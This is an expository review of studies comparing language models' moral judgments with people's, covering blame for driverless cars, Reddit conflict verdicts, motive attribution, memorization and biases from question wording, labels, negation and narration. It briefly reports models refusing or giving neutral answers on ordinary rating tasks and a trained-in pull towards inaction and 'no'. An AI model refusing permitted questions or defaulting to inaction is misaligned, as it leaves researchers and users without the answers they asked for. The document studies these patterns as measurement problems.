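Researchers have given people and models the same vignette about blame. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models share people's tendency to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same crash. They used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and collected the answers in 2023 by typing the questions into ChatGPT and treating each new chat as a participant.

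One comparison used a published Chinese vignette in which a partly automated car kills a pedestrian. In the original study, 325 people gave the human driver 7.42 points of blame out of 10 and the automated system and its manufacturer 7.92. GPT-4 gave them 8.30 and 9.01, while GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference.

The models might have read about that study during training, so Chu and colleagues wrote a new vignette. On a cold and windy day, a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid a car that suddenly changes lanes, and the supermarket's vehicle loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. In one version the vehicle has a human driver, and in the other it is fully automated. The researchers collected answers from 259 Chinese participants and from 117 chats per version with each model. The table shows average blame, with standard deviations in brackets.

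| Respondents | Human driver | Machine driver | Difference in points | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 (2.40) | 6.73 (2.65) | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 (0.66) | 6.38 (0.89) | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 (0.91) | 6.72 (0.99) | 2.92 | 3.05 |

GPT-4 rated the machine almost the same as people did (6.72 against 6.73), but it was much more lenient than people towards the human driver. The difference between its two ratings was therefore about twice as large as people's. The researchers would not have seen this disagreement if they had asked only about the machine.

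GPT-4's difference looks five times as large as people's when measured in standard deviations, because this measure divides the difference by the spread of the answers, and GPT-4's answers varied far less. Dividing its 2.92-point difference by the human spread instead gives about 1.2 standard deviations. Comparisons between people and models should therefore report differences in scale points as well as standardised effects.

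The difference may not reflect prejudice against machines, since the blame question for the machine covered both the driving system and its manufacturer. On the path model, people deserve more blame for an accident if they were able to prevent it, and a company with years to design the vehicle had more opportunity to do so than a driver with a moment to react. Chu and colleagues leave open whether the harsher judgment is justified.

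### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

Short vignettes leave out most of what people argue about in real disputes. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used longer cases from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. They gave seven models 10,826 posts and five verdicts to choose from: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information. They compared the models' verdicts with the one in each post's most popular comment.

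In one post, a woman refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The top commenter blamed the woman, saying a possible pregnancy was the wrong time to teach her sister confidence. Most of the models instead weighed the sister's anxiety against her need to become independent. The seven models gave four different verdicts.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for systematic disagreement.

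| Model | Agreement with Reddit | Agreement with itself when asked again | Posts where it blamed only the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 75% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.21 | 0.65 | 88% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.17 | 0.89 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 55% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.03 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.52 | 0.71 | 8% |

Percentages of agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. On Reddit, 76% of the top comments blamed only the other party, so a program that always gave this verdict would agree with Reddit on 76% of posts, but its alpha would be about −0.1.

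Claude Haiku gave the most consistent verdicts but agreed with Reddit much less than GPT-4 did. Llama 2 7B blamed the poster alone in 79% of cases, so its verdicts reflect a general tendency to blame the poster more than the details of each conflict.

The models did somewhat better as a group. When more of them chose one of the two common verdicts, a larger share of commenters had chosen it too. These models often disagreed with each other, so they had more individual errors to cancel out than the models that estimated everyday norms. But Sachdeva and van Nuenen don't show that the group was more accurate than GPT-4 alone. All seven models are old and most are small, so the low agreement is weak evidence about current models.

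### The same verdict for different reasons

A model may give the same verdict as people but describe the case differently. Chu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on four accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree. In an earlier study, Americans had rated a driverless car's action as more harmful and more intentional than a human driver's. GPT-4 also rated it as more harmful, but as less intentional, usually explaining that a car runs on algorithms and has no intentions.

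Wu and Dreher (2026) examined this kind of difference more closely in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. In their vignette, a physician knows about fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales, and the researchers compared these ratings with those from two published human samples. The table shows how much the ratings rose when the physician reported the fraud, with the first sample as the human comparison.

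| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting out of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both gave a higher character rating to a physician who reported the fraud. People also rated this physician as more hostile, but no keener to help others. Every model rated the physician as keener to help, and none raised its hostility rating as much as people did. In four of the five models, hostility ratings were also less strongly linked to character ratings than they were for people.

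Blame depends partly on motives, so a model that rates this physician as people do could still differ from them on a case where the judgment depends entirely on whether the agent acted out of spite.

Wu and Dreher also give an example of how little a high correlation can mean. Llama 3.1 8B's average character ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, but the correlation used only four averages, one for each thing the physician could do. The model rated staying silent (4.09) and going to the newspaper (4.08) as almost equally good, which misses one of the main contrasts in the story.

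Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found a similar pattern across 500 short cases. Models often agreed with the majority of human annotators, but even when they did, they gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect, promises and what people deserve. The models' explanations are weaker evidence than their ratings, because the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict. Still, researchers can't assume that a model with the same verdicts as people will show why people judge as they do.

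### Have the models seen the vignettes before?

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. The scenarios came from published psychology studies, so the model's training data may have included them, and perhaps the results too. If so, the high correlation would partly reflect memorization.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) criticised this line of work in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They reworded 30 of the scenarios so that their meaning changed, and found that models matched people less well on the new versions. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied that some of the new versions made little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People found the new versions more confusing than the originals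 and disagreed more about them. After the researchers controlled for confusion and disagreement, the models' extra error on the reworded scenarios fell from 1.08 to 0.44 points on a nine-point scale and was no longer statistically reliable. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, a real difference of up to about one point remains possible.

In a better test, Dillion and colleagues took 72 published scenarios, wrote a new and sensible variation of each, and had 727 Americans rate them from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). Four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.98 for the published scenarios and at 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones. The average error was only 0.08 points higher for the new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Memorization may have helped the models a little, but it can't explain most of their agreement with people.

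The new driving vignette also suggests that GPT-3.5 wasn't just repeating known results. It gave the machine higher blame ratings in this vignette but not in the published one, and we would expect the opposite if it were repeating those results. A model may still have learned from many stories similar to a new vignette, but people have also learned from such stories.

GPT-5's ratings of new scenarios were close to people's, with a root-mean-square error of 1.0 point. The average ratings from two random halves of the human sample were closer to each other, typically differing by about 0.2 points.

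There is little evidence on newer models. Wu and Dreher published in September 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest model Dillion and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from August 2025. Newer models haven't always matched people's ratings more closely. GPT-5 made larger errors than GPT-4.5 on everyday norms, and larger errors than Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller model, on the moral scenarios. A more capable 2026 model therefore won't necessarily be closer to people.

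### A thousand answers from one model

Many researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly and analyse the answers as if each came from a different person, which can make results look more certain than they are. GPT-4's blame rating for the human driver has a standard error of about 0.08 points (0.91 divided by the square root of 117), compared with about 0.2 for people. The smaller error reflects only how precisely the researchers measured this version of GPT-4's average answer to this prompt. Running more chats with it would not show how another model would answer.

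Models' answers also vary less than people's. *AI as Respondent* (2026) gave models a survey about families and found that their ratings had a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people's, even though the models were answering as people with realistic backgrounds. In the whistleblower study, 45% to 71% of responses, depending on the model, gave the highest possible rating on all three questions about duty. When many ratings are at the top of the scale, researchers can't tell whether a model would have rated the cases differently on a scale that went higher.

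Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two models' ratings of 60 scenarios with those of 940 people, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly on 52 of the scenarios. The models rated good acts better and bad acts worse than people did. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Part of that difference is probably because an average of many people's ratings can take more values than a single rating can.

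Asking a model to estimate how much people disagree works better than asking it to rate the same scenario many times. Dillion and colleagues drew 500 ratings of each scenario from each model, and this was consistently among the worst ways to reproduce the spread of human answers. The models generally came closer when asked what percentage of people would choose each rating, or what the average and standard deviation would be. The best method depended on the model, and Qwen-3-32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. These estimates are again predictions about people, so a model may correctly predict that people will disagree about a scenario and still give it almost the same rating every time.

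Describing a particular person to the model helps less. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 16,000 people from 32 countries and asked it to predict how each had answered questions about family values. Its predictions correlated with the real answers at only 0.28, explaining about 8% of the variation.

### Refusals and neutral answers

Models sometimes decline to answer or choose a neutral number instead of taking a position. In the first driving study, GPT-3.5 answered 5 out of 10 in 23.6% of cases, often with a statement that it has no feelings or only offers a neutral assessment. GPT-4 answered 5 in 2.1% of cases. Chu and colleagues asked again up to three times when a model refused or gave a range, but they kept answers of 5.

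Such answers bring averages closer together. Suppose a model would give one driver 8 points of blame and the other 6, but answers 5 for both in a quarter of the chats. The averages become 7.25 and 5.75, so the difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. The fives could therefore have made a difference in GPT-3.5's ratings look smaller, but at this rate they could not have made a large one disappear.

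Leaving these answers out can introduce a different bias. If a model refuses more often when the crash is worse, the remaining answers come mostly from milder cases. In the study of Reddit posts this hardly mattered, because the models refused less than 0.1% of the time. But in most chats GPT-3.5 refused to rate its negative feelings about the supermarket crash, so an average of the few ratings it gave would mean very little. Researchers can check for the problem by reporting refusals and neutral answers separately for each version of a vignette, and by calculating the results with and without the neutral answers.

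## Does the form of the question change a model's verdict?

Some people answer "no" both when asked whether a speech should be allowed and when asked whether it should be forbidden. Language models contradict themselves in the same way, often more strongly, and they also change their answers when the options are relabeled or reordered. A researcher who asks a model only one question about a case therefore can't tell how much the form of the question affected the answer.

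An early remedy was to ask each question in several forms and average the answers. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios one action was clearly better ("Should I stop for a pedestrian on the road?"), and in the other 680 neither was ("Should I tell a white lie?"). They presented each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the two actions in either order, and averaged each model's choices over all six.

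A model that averages 50% across the six forms may be undecided under every form, or it may always choose one action under three forms and always choose the other under the remaining three. Scherrer and colleagues added a measure of consistency to distinguish these cases. Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios, but some looked undecided only because their answers changed with the wording. The average also depends on which forms are included, and there is no rule for choosing them.

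### Labels and order

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested whether a result published by Takemoto would hold under small changes to the prompt. Takemoto had given models the "Moral Machine" dilemmas, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent chooses who dies. He had reported that most models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

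Oh and Demberg reproduced the result for one of these models, Llama 2 7B. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's preferences reversed, and it nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer.

In Takemoto's data, the option that saved more people was Case 1 in 6,256 scenarios and Case 2 in 2,086. A model that answered "Case 1" every time would therefore have seemed to favour the larger group by three to one. If larger groups had appeared equally often under both labels, that model should have shown no preference for them.

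After balancing the data, Oh and Demberg compared 16 versions of the prompt, which differed in labels, order, punctuation and minor wording. Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice in all 16 versions for 12.6% of the scenarios, and three smaller models did so for 1.3% or less. This is a strict test, because a model with an independent 10% chance of changing its answer in each of the other 15 versions would pass on only about a fifth of the scenarios.

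Scenarios that differed in a single respect are more informative. Oh and Demberg counted a choice as changed unless three prompts all produced the same one, so random guessing would produce a change 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B changed 16% of its choices between humans and pets, 22% between more and fewer people, and 70% between men and women. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, suggest a narrower conclusion, that it had fairly stable preferences about species and numbers and almost none about gender. A model with no preference between saving men and saving women will choose according to whatever else is in the prompt.

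Mistral 7B's choices seem more likely to reflect a preference for a position than for a label. The model changed 10% of its choices when the two labels were swapped but the scenarios stayed in place, and 78% when the scenarios traded places. Oh and Demberg read this as a preference for a label, but a model with that preference would have changed its choice in both cases.

### Doing nothing and saying no

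Models can also favour an answer because it commits them to inaction. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to equal harm caused by acting. People have this bias, and *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found it to be stronger in models.

In the first study, 285 people from a representative American sample and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Thirteen of the dilemmas set a moral rule against the greater good, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In these, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. The other nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of the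 group, such as whether to save water during a drought. In these, the models were more altruistic than people.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. People chose it about half the time in both cases. For example, helping a roommate could mean leaving an important call, or staying with the roommate instead of joining the call. A researcher who used only cases where helping meant doing nothing would conclude that models are almost perfectly altruistic.

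Cheung and colleagues found that the models had a separate bias towards answering "no" in a second study, which included 474 people, and again in a third, which included 491 people and used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. The third study asked about a behaviour and about its opposite, so a consistent respondent would have to switch between yes and no. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while the four models' differences ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. The researchers describe this bias as absent in people. That holds for these dilemmas, but wording has changed people's answers more on other questions.

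Both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed both biases, while the version without chatbot training showed neither. A third version, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments and also showed neither, so extra training alone doesn't cause them. The comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't identify which part of chatbot training is responsible.

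Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of omission bias in *OMIT the Action*, with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend waits for instructions, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the other the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?" A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, so a view about what is best for the deer can't explain both answers. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias, and "yes" to both as action bias.

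A model that guessed at random would show each bias in 25% of pairs. Among the eight models tested, omission bias ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, and it was lower in the larger of two models from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most action bias, at 22.7%, so its low rate of omission bias doesn't mean it was the most consistent. Lee and colleagues measured these rates on hard cases, keeping only scenarios on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher reached conflicting verdicts. Omission bias averaged about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random selection.

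The test doesn't separate omission bias from a preference for "no", because "no" means doing nothing in both versions. A model that tends to say "no" but has no bias toward inaction would get the same score as one with omission bias. Asking "Will you let your friend carry on?" would help, because "yes" would then mean doing nothing.

Telling the model how to reason had mixed effects. Average omission bias fell when the model reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle before answering. It rose when the model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, or imagined the reversed situation. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that chooses inaction early may go on to justify that choice. The two instructions that reduced omission bias also increased action bias, so they partly replaced one inconsistency with another.

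### Separating stance from the answer word

If a prompt ends with "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", a model that replies "yes" endorses the action, but it also uses the word "yes" and picks the first option. If the model also says "yes" when asked whether it opposes the action, it may be affirming whatever the question proposes, favouring the word "yes", or favouring the first option. Reversing the question reveals the inconsistency but doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

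Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the features by crossing them, varying each independently so that every combination occurred. The study used 20 established dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one option follows from weighing harms and benefits and the other from a moral rule. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered the dilemmas in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model could reason before answering.

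A respondent's stance is the side it takes on a case once we remove the effects of the response form. Huang estimates it from a pair of questions. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the cost-benefit option when endorsing it takes a "yes" ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability that it endorses the same option when this takes a "no" ("Do you oppose?"). Then

stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

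bias: b = p₊ − p₋

A real preference for the option raises both probabilities, so it shows in the sum. A habit of saying "no" lowers p₊ and raises p₋, so it shows in the difference. Both results run from −1 to +1.

Suppose a model says "yes" to the approve question 30% of the time and "no" to the oppose question 90% of the time. Then z = 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = +0.2, and b = 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The model leans slightly towards the option and strongly towards the word "no". A researcher who used only the approve question would report that the model rejects the option 70% of the time, while one who used only the oppose question would report 90% support.

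The bias b also determines the share of "yes" answers across the two questions, which is (1 + b)/2. A respondent who never contradicts itself answers "yes" to exactly one of them, so its share is 50%. In the example, the share is 20%.

Huang asked each pair of questions twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" first, to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. The average of the two biases is the effect of the word, and half the difference between them is the effect of position. Another set of questions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which label stood for the affirmative answer, and which option came first. Huang calls any remaining preference for the affirmative answer "verdict attachment", since it can't come from the words "yes" and "no", the labels or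 the order.

The table shows three models with reasoning turned off. Negative numbers indicate a pull towards "no" or towards the option printed last.

| Model | Bias with "yes" printed first | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

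Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to about 95% of the questions that printed "yes" first, whether they asked about approving or opposing. It favoured both the word "no" and the second option, which in these questions were the same answer. With "no" printed first, the two preferences worked against each other and the bias shrank to −0.49. With neutral labels, Sonnet 4.5 had no reliable preference for affirming or denying. Some of its replies were unreadable, so the sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction.

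GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary check that only reverses the question. But with neutral labels it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, agreeing too often both that it approved and that it opposed. This preference was reliable in all fifteen combinations of labels and reasoning level that Huang tested. The near-zero result with "yes" and "no" may reflect two biases that cancel out, one towards affirming and one against the word "yes", since answering "yes" both affirms and uses that word. Huang points out that this isn't sycophancy, because the prompts expressed no opinion for the model to agree with.

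A check that only reverses the question would therefore rank Sonnet 4.5 as the worst model and Luna as one of the best. Every configuration showed at least one reliable bias, and neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which biases it had. No fixed correction can work for all models, and one that works for a given version may not work for the next.

The study's 1.35 million trials give a very precise estimate of each model's answer to each question, but they cover few dilemmas. Most results use only 18, because some models refused to answer two about animals. Huang therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling dilemmas rather than replies.

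### Ratings as a reference

The formulas remove a bias only if it affects both questions about equally, so Huang also measured stance without any yes/no questions. Each model rated how acceptable each option was, in 24 versions of the rating question that varied the scale (0–10 or 0–100), which end was the high one, and the wording. Huang rescaled the ratings to 0–1 and subtracted the rule-based option's average from the cost-benefit option's average. For example, a model that averaged 0.7 for the cost-benefit option and 0.4 for the rule-based option would have a stance of +0.3.

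The study sent each version to the model as a separate request, so the model couldn't adjust one rating to match another. The rating-scale estimates still differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, depending on the configuration, whereas yes/no biases reached 0.91 on a scale of the same length.

With this reference, Huang could check where the yes/no biases occur. They are largest on dilemmas where a model's ratings of the two options are nearly equal. Huang describes this with the equation

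p± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the stance from the ratings, m is how far the response form shifts the model, and s is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as θ changes. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.2 as an illustration. On a dilemma where the model is evenly split (θ = 0), it endorses the option 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. Where it clearly favours the option (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The same model looks unreliable in the first case and reliable in the second.

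Philosophers' ratings of trolley dilemmas followed a similar pattern. For models, this pattern means that a small bias may reflect the dilemmas more than the model. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, had almost no word bias even though it was close to evenly split on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, which is good evidence that the answer word doesn't sway it. Gemini 3 Flash was close to evenly split on only three. Its overall bias was small, seemingly because a pull towards "no" offset an opposite pull towards the first option.

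Letting a model reason helps with some biases more than others. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's total bias by 0.70. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect but left the word effect in place. GPT-5.6-Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22 as its reasoning level rose, but its bias on ordinary reversed questions barely changed, so those questions alone would not have shown the improvement. Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99.1% of its replies.

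### Answers in free text

Researchers can also remove the fixed answers. Huang showed models the dilemma and the two courses of action and asked them to state a decision in their own words. A separate model, the judge, then recorded which course the reply had chosen, or that it had chosen neither, without assessing which course was right.

The subjects could have avoided taking a side, but two judges from different companies both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. The judges gave the same label to 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made a decision at all. Swapping the order of the judge's options or relabelling them did not reverse any decision.

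Agreement between judges shows only that the replies were clear. To check whether they expressed a stable stance, Huang compared the free-text decisions across dilemmas with the ratings and with the stance calculated from balanced yes/no questions. The median correlation was 0.87 in both cases, so three quite different methods put the dilemmas in much the same order. The free-text prompt still has to describe the two courses of action in some order, so it may not remove every effect of presentation.

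### When "yes" can mean "I disagree"

A yes/no answer has to be interpreted even if the model has no bias towards either word. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with "No" (I don't agree) or "Yes" (that's right, I don't). In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") in reply to a neutral negative question normally confirms the negative. German and French have words for contradicting a negative, *doch* and *si*. A readout that counts every "yes" as agreement will therefore misclassify some replies.

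In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) measured how often the form of the question changes a model's verdict. They collected 1.1 million replies to 85 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes and 20 new stories. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They varied the question ("Was what Finn did wrong?" or "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?") and also used the opposite term ("right"). They asked for a free sentence, a sentence beginning with a verdict word, a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no", or a letter that stood for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did."

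Two methods scored each reply that began with "yes" or "no". A fixed rule used only the first word, while a judge model classified what the whole sentence asserted. The two methods disagreed on 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. When stronger judges re-examined disagreements after negative questions, they agreed with the whole-sentence reading in 93% to 96% of cases. After plain questions they did so only about half the time, so some of the 3.3% were the original judge's mistakes.

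The consequences are clearer in a model's profile, the list of its average judgments on all the stories in one language. After negative questions, profiles based on the first word of each reply had a median correlation of only 0.67 with profiles based on the whole sentence, although both came from the same replies. The whole-sentence profiles correlated at 0.94 with profiles from the free sentences, in which the models didn't have to start with "yes" or "no". The negative question had therefore changed how the models used "yes" but hardly changed their judgments.

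A researcher could try to correct the readout for each language, but the meaning of "yes" also depends on how the question expresses the negative. The table shows how often "yes" affirmed the term in the question, as when "yes" to "Do you not agree?" meant "I agree", averaged over the eight models. A value below 0.50 means that "yes" more often confirmed the negative.

| Language | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | "Wasn't it wrong?" | "Do you not agree?" |
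|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| French | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Japanese | 0.80 | not tested | 0.42 |
| Korean | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The column headings are English examples of each construction, and questions in the other languages used the closest equivalents. Models also differed within a column. For English questions like "Do you not agree?", the share ranged from 0.01 for one model to 0.50 for another, and at 0.50 a "yes" gives no information about the verdict.

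Across models and languages, the first-word readout's average correlation with published American ratings of the vignettes was 0.60 after plain questions and 0.25 after negative ones, while free sentences correlated with the same ratings at 0.63 after both. A researcher who relied on the first-word readout might mistake this kind of error for a finding about values and conclude that the negative question had made the models' moral judgments less like people's.

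### Does a model keep its judgments in another language?

Once the researchers read the answers correctly, a model's judgments differed less between languages than they did from other models' judgments. With the lettered statements, the same model's profiles in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.81 for two models' profiles in the same language. The average difference per story, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10 between languages and 0.15 between models.

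Huang and colleagues then removed what all models had in common in each language, leaving only how each model differed from the others. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the most similar remaining profile belonged to the same model in another language, compared with about 5 expected by chance. With free sentences, the figure was only 15. One possible reason is that free sentences usually gave the same verdict every time, which leaves fewer small differences to identify a model by. With free sentences, 81% of story scores were at one end of the scale, compared with 49% for the lettered statements.

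The results are weak evidence about how cultures differ. Most of the stories came from an American set, the versions in other languages were machine translations, and no native speaker reviewed the Korean and French ones. On clear violations, one model's verdicts in two languages were also no more alike than two models' verdicts in the same language, because nearly every model condemned the act in every language.

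Habits of answering varied more. After plain questions, every model favoured "no" in every language, and "yes" made up about 39% of the answers, when consistency would have required 50%. The strength of this preference depended on the combination of model and language. Its direction isn't fixed either, since Sonnet 5 favoured "no" here but had the strongest preference for "yes" of any model in Huang's dilemmas. With lettered statements, models slightly preferred the one listed second and the one that repeated the question's term, so reversing the order of the statements corrects only for the first of these preferences.

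### Which response forms agree?

The table compares response forms in the multilingual study. Each figure is a median over the 48 combinations of model and language. The middle column gives the correlation after removing the judgments that all models share, and the last column gives the average difference per story on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Correlation | After removing shared judgments | Difference per story |
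|---|---|---|---|
| Free sentence and lettered statements, plain question | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Free sentence and first word "yes" or "no", plain question | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Free sentences, plain and negative question | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Lettered statements, plain and negative question | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| First word "yes" or "no", plain and negative question | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

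The forms agree well on which acts are worse, except when the verdict is taken from the first word of the answer to a negative question. Plain yes/no questions agree with the other forms only because the researchers averaged over opposite wordings, so the wording of a single yes/no question can still skew the verdict. Huang and colleagues recommend reading the whole sentence, or using lettered statements balanced across wordings and orders.

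Results from the different forms are less consistent about how a particular model differs from the others. All the models condemn the serious violations and accept the harmless acts, and this alone produces high correlations. Once this shared pattern is removed, the correlation between free sentences and lettered statements drops from 0.92 to 0.49. Either form is adequate to test whether a model can tell a grave wrong from a trivial one, but a researcher who claims that one model is stricter than another about, for example, disloyalty should show the difference with both.

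In the multilingual study, 85% of the free sentences clearly favored one side, compared with 99% of the lettered answers. The other free sentences often added conditions or described merit in both sides, which may be the most accurate account of the model's position. A forced choice turns such a reply into a verdict, so it is better to count these replies separately, as refusals are.

Balancing the response form can't remove omission bias, because the story determines which options involve acting. A model biased toward doing nothing can give the same verdict in free text, on a rating scale and in lettered answers. To detect the bias, researchers need a second version of the story in which doing nothing leads to the opposite outcome, as in the deer example.

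The choice of moral terms also affects a model's verdicts. When Huang and colleagues changed the pair of terms in the lettered statements, for example from wrong and right to oppose and support, a model's profile correlated with its earlier one at 0.82. When they kept the terms and changed the model, the correlation was 0.72. Measured by how far the correlation falls below 1, changing the terms altered the results more than half as much as changing the model. Comparisons between models are therefore safest when every model gets the same terms and the result holds for more than one pair.

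## Does the way the story is told change a model's verdict?

Balancing the answer options does nothing about the story, which always has a narrator and a selection of details. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how much the telling matters, using 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) judged every altered version once, which gave 129,156 verdicts. There were three kinds of change:

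- Surface edits remove a minor sentence, change a trivial detail such as the weather, or add an irrelevant sentence.
- Point-of-view rewrites retell the whole post without references to Reddit, either in the first person, ending with a question like "Am I at fault?", or in the third person, about "the main person".
- Persuasion cues add a sentence that should make the narrator look worse ("Most people I talked to say I overreacted") or better ("I don't think I did anything wrong here").

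Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that the central conflict was intact in all of them.

### Flip rates and the noise floor

The models also judged each original post three times. A verdict counts as flipped if it differs from the model's most common verdict on the original. The noise floor in the table is the share of original posts on which a model's three verdicts were not all the same.

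| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

To interpret a flip rate, we need to know how often the model changes its verdict when it gets exactly the same text again. If it does so in 8% of cases, an edit that has no effect will also appear to flip about 8% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits as noise and the 24.3% for changes in point of view as a real effect.

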